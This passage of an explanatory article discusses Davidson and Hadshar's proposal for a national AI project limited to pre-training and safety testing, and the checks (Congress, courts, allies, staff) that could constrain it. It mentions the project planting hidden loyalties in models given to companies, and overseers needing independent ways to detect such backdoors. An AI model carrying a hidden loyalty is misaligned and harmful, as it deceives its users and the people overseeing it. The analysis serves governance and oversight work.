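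Davidson and Hadshar suggest a smaller project that would do only pre-training (the first and most expensive stage of building a model) and safety testing. Private companies would adapt and sell its models, and the project would have to give them access to models nearly as good as its best. The public would get good AI at competitive prices, and the companies would employ experts who knew the models well enough to notice some kinds of abuse.

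The companies would also complain loudly if the project cut them off, but depending on it for their next model would make them reluctant to criticise it. The project could put a hidden loyalty into a model before the companies received it. They might find the loyalty if they had the model weights, but sharing the weights would make theft easier. Having models nearly as good as the project's might not be enough if one more generation gave the project a huge advantage. Under the September ruling, officials might be able to label a company a supply-chain risk for training its version to refuse something.

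Competing companies share their technology because they need customers, whereas a national project would share it only because of a policy its leaders could reverse. Davidson and Hadshar therefore ask what would stop a project "from ignoring the checks and balances once it has huge amounts of power". At first, several groups could stop it.

| Who might enforce the rules | Why the project would need them at first | When it might stop needing them |
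|---|---|---|
| Congress | It votes the money | The project earns enough from its own AI |
| Courts | Officials normally obey their orders | Officials can act without people who insist on obeying the law |
| Allied governments | Their countries make the chips and the machines that print them | The project has all the chips it needs |
| The project's staff | They do the research | AI systems do it instead |

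Good rules would keep the project dependent on others for as long as possible. Davidson and Hadshar suggest restricting its right to make money, pay for advertising, invest in the media or lobby politicians. A ban on earning money would force it to return to Congress for funding every year, though it would also make the project far more expensive for taxpayers. Allies could insist on inspectors inside the project before they supplied more chips. But their leverage would fall quickly in a software-driven intelligence explosion, because it could run on chips the project already had.

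Congress and the courts could also use AI to oversee the project. If their systems were as capable as the project's, they could check its work much faster than people could alone. But with only one developer, those systems would have to come from the project, and the overseers would need an independent way to check them for hidden loyalties.
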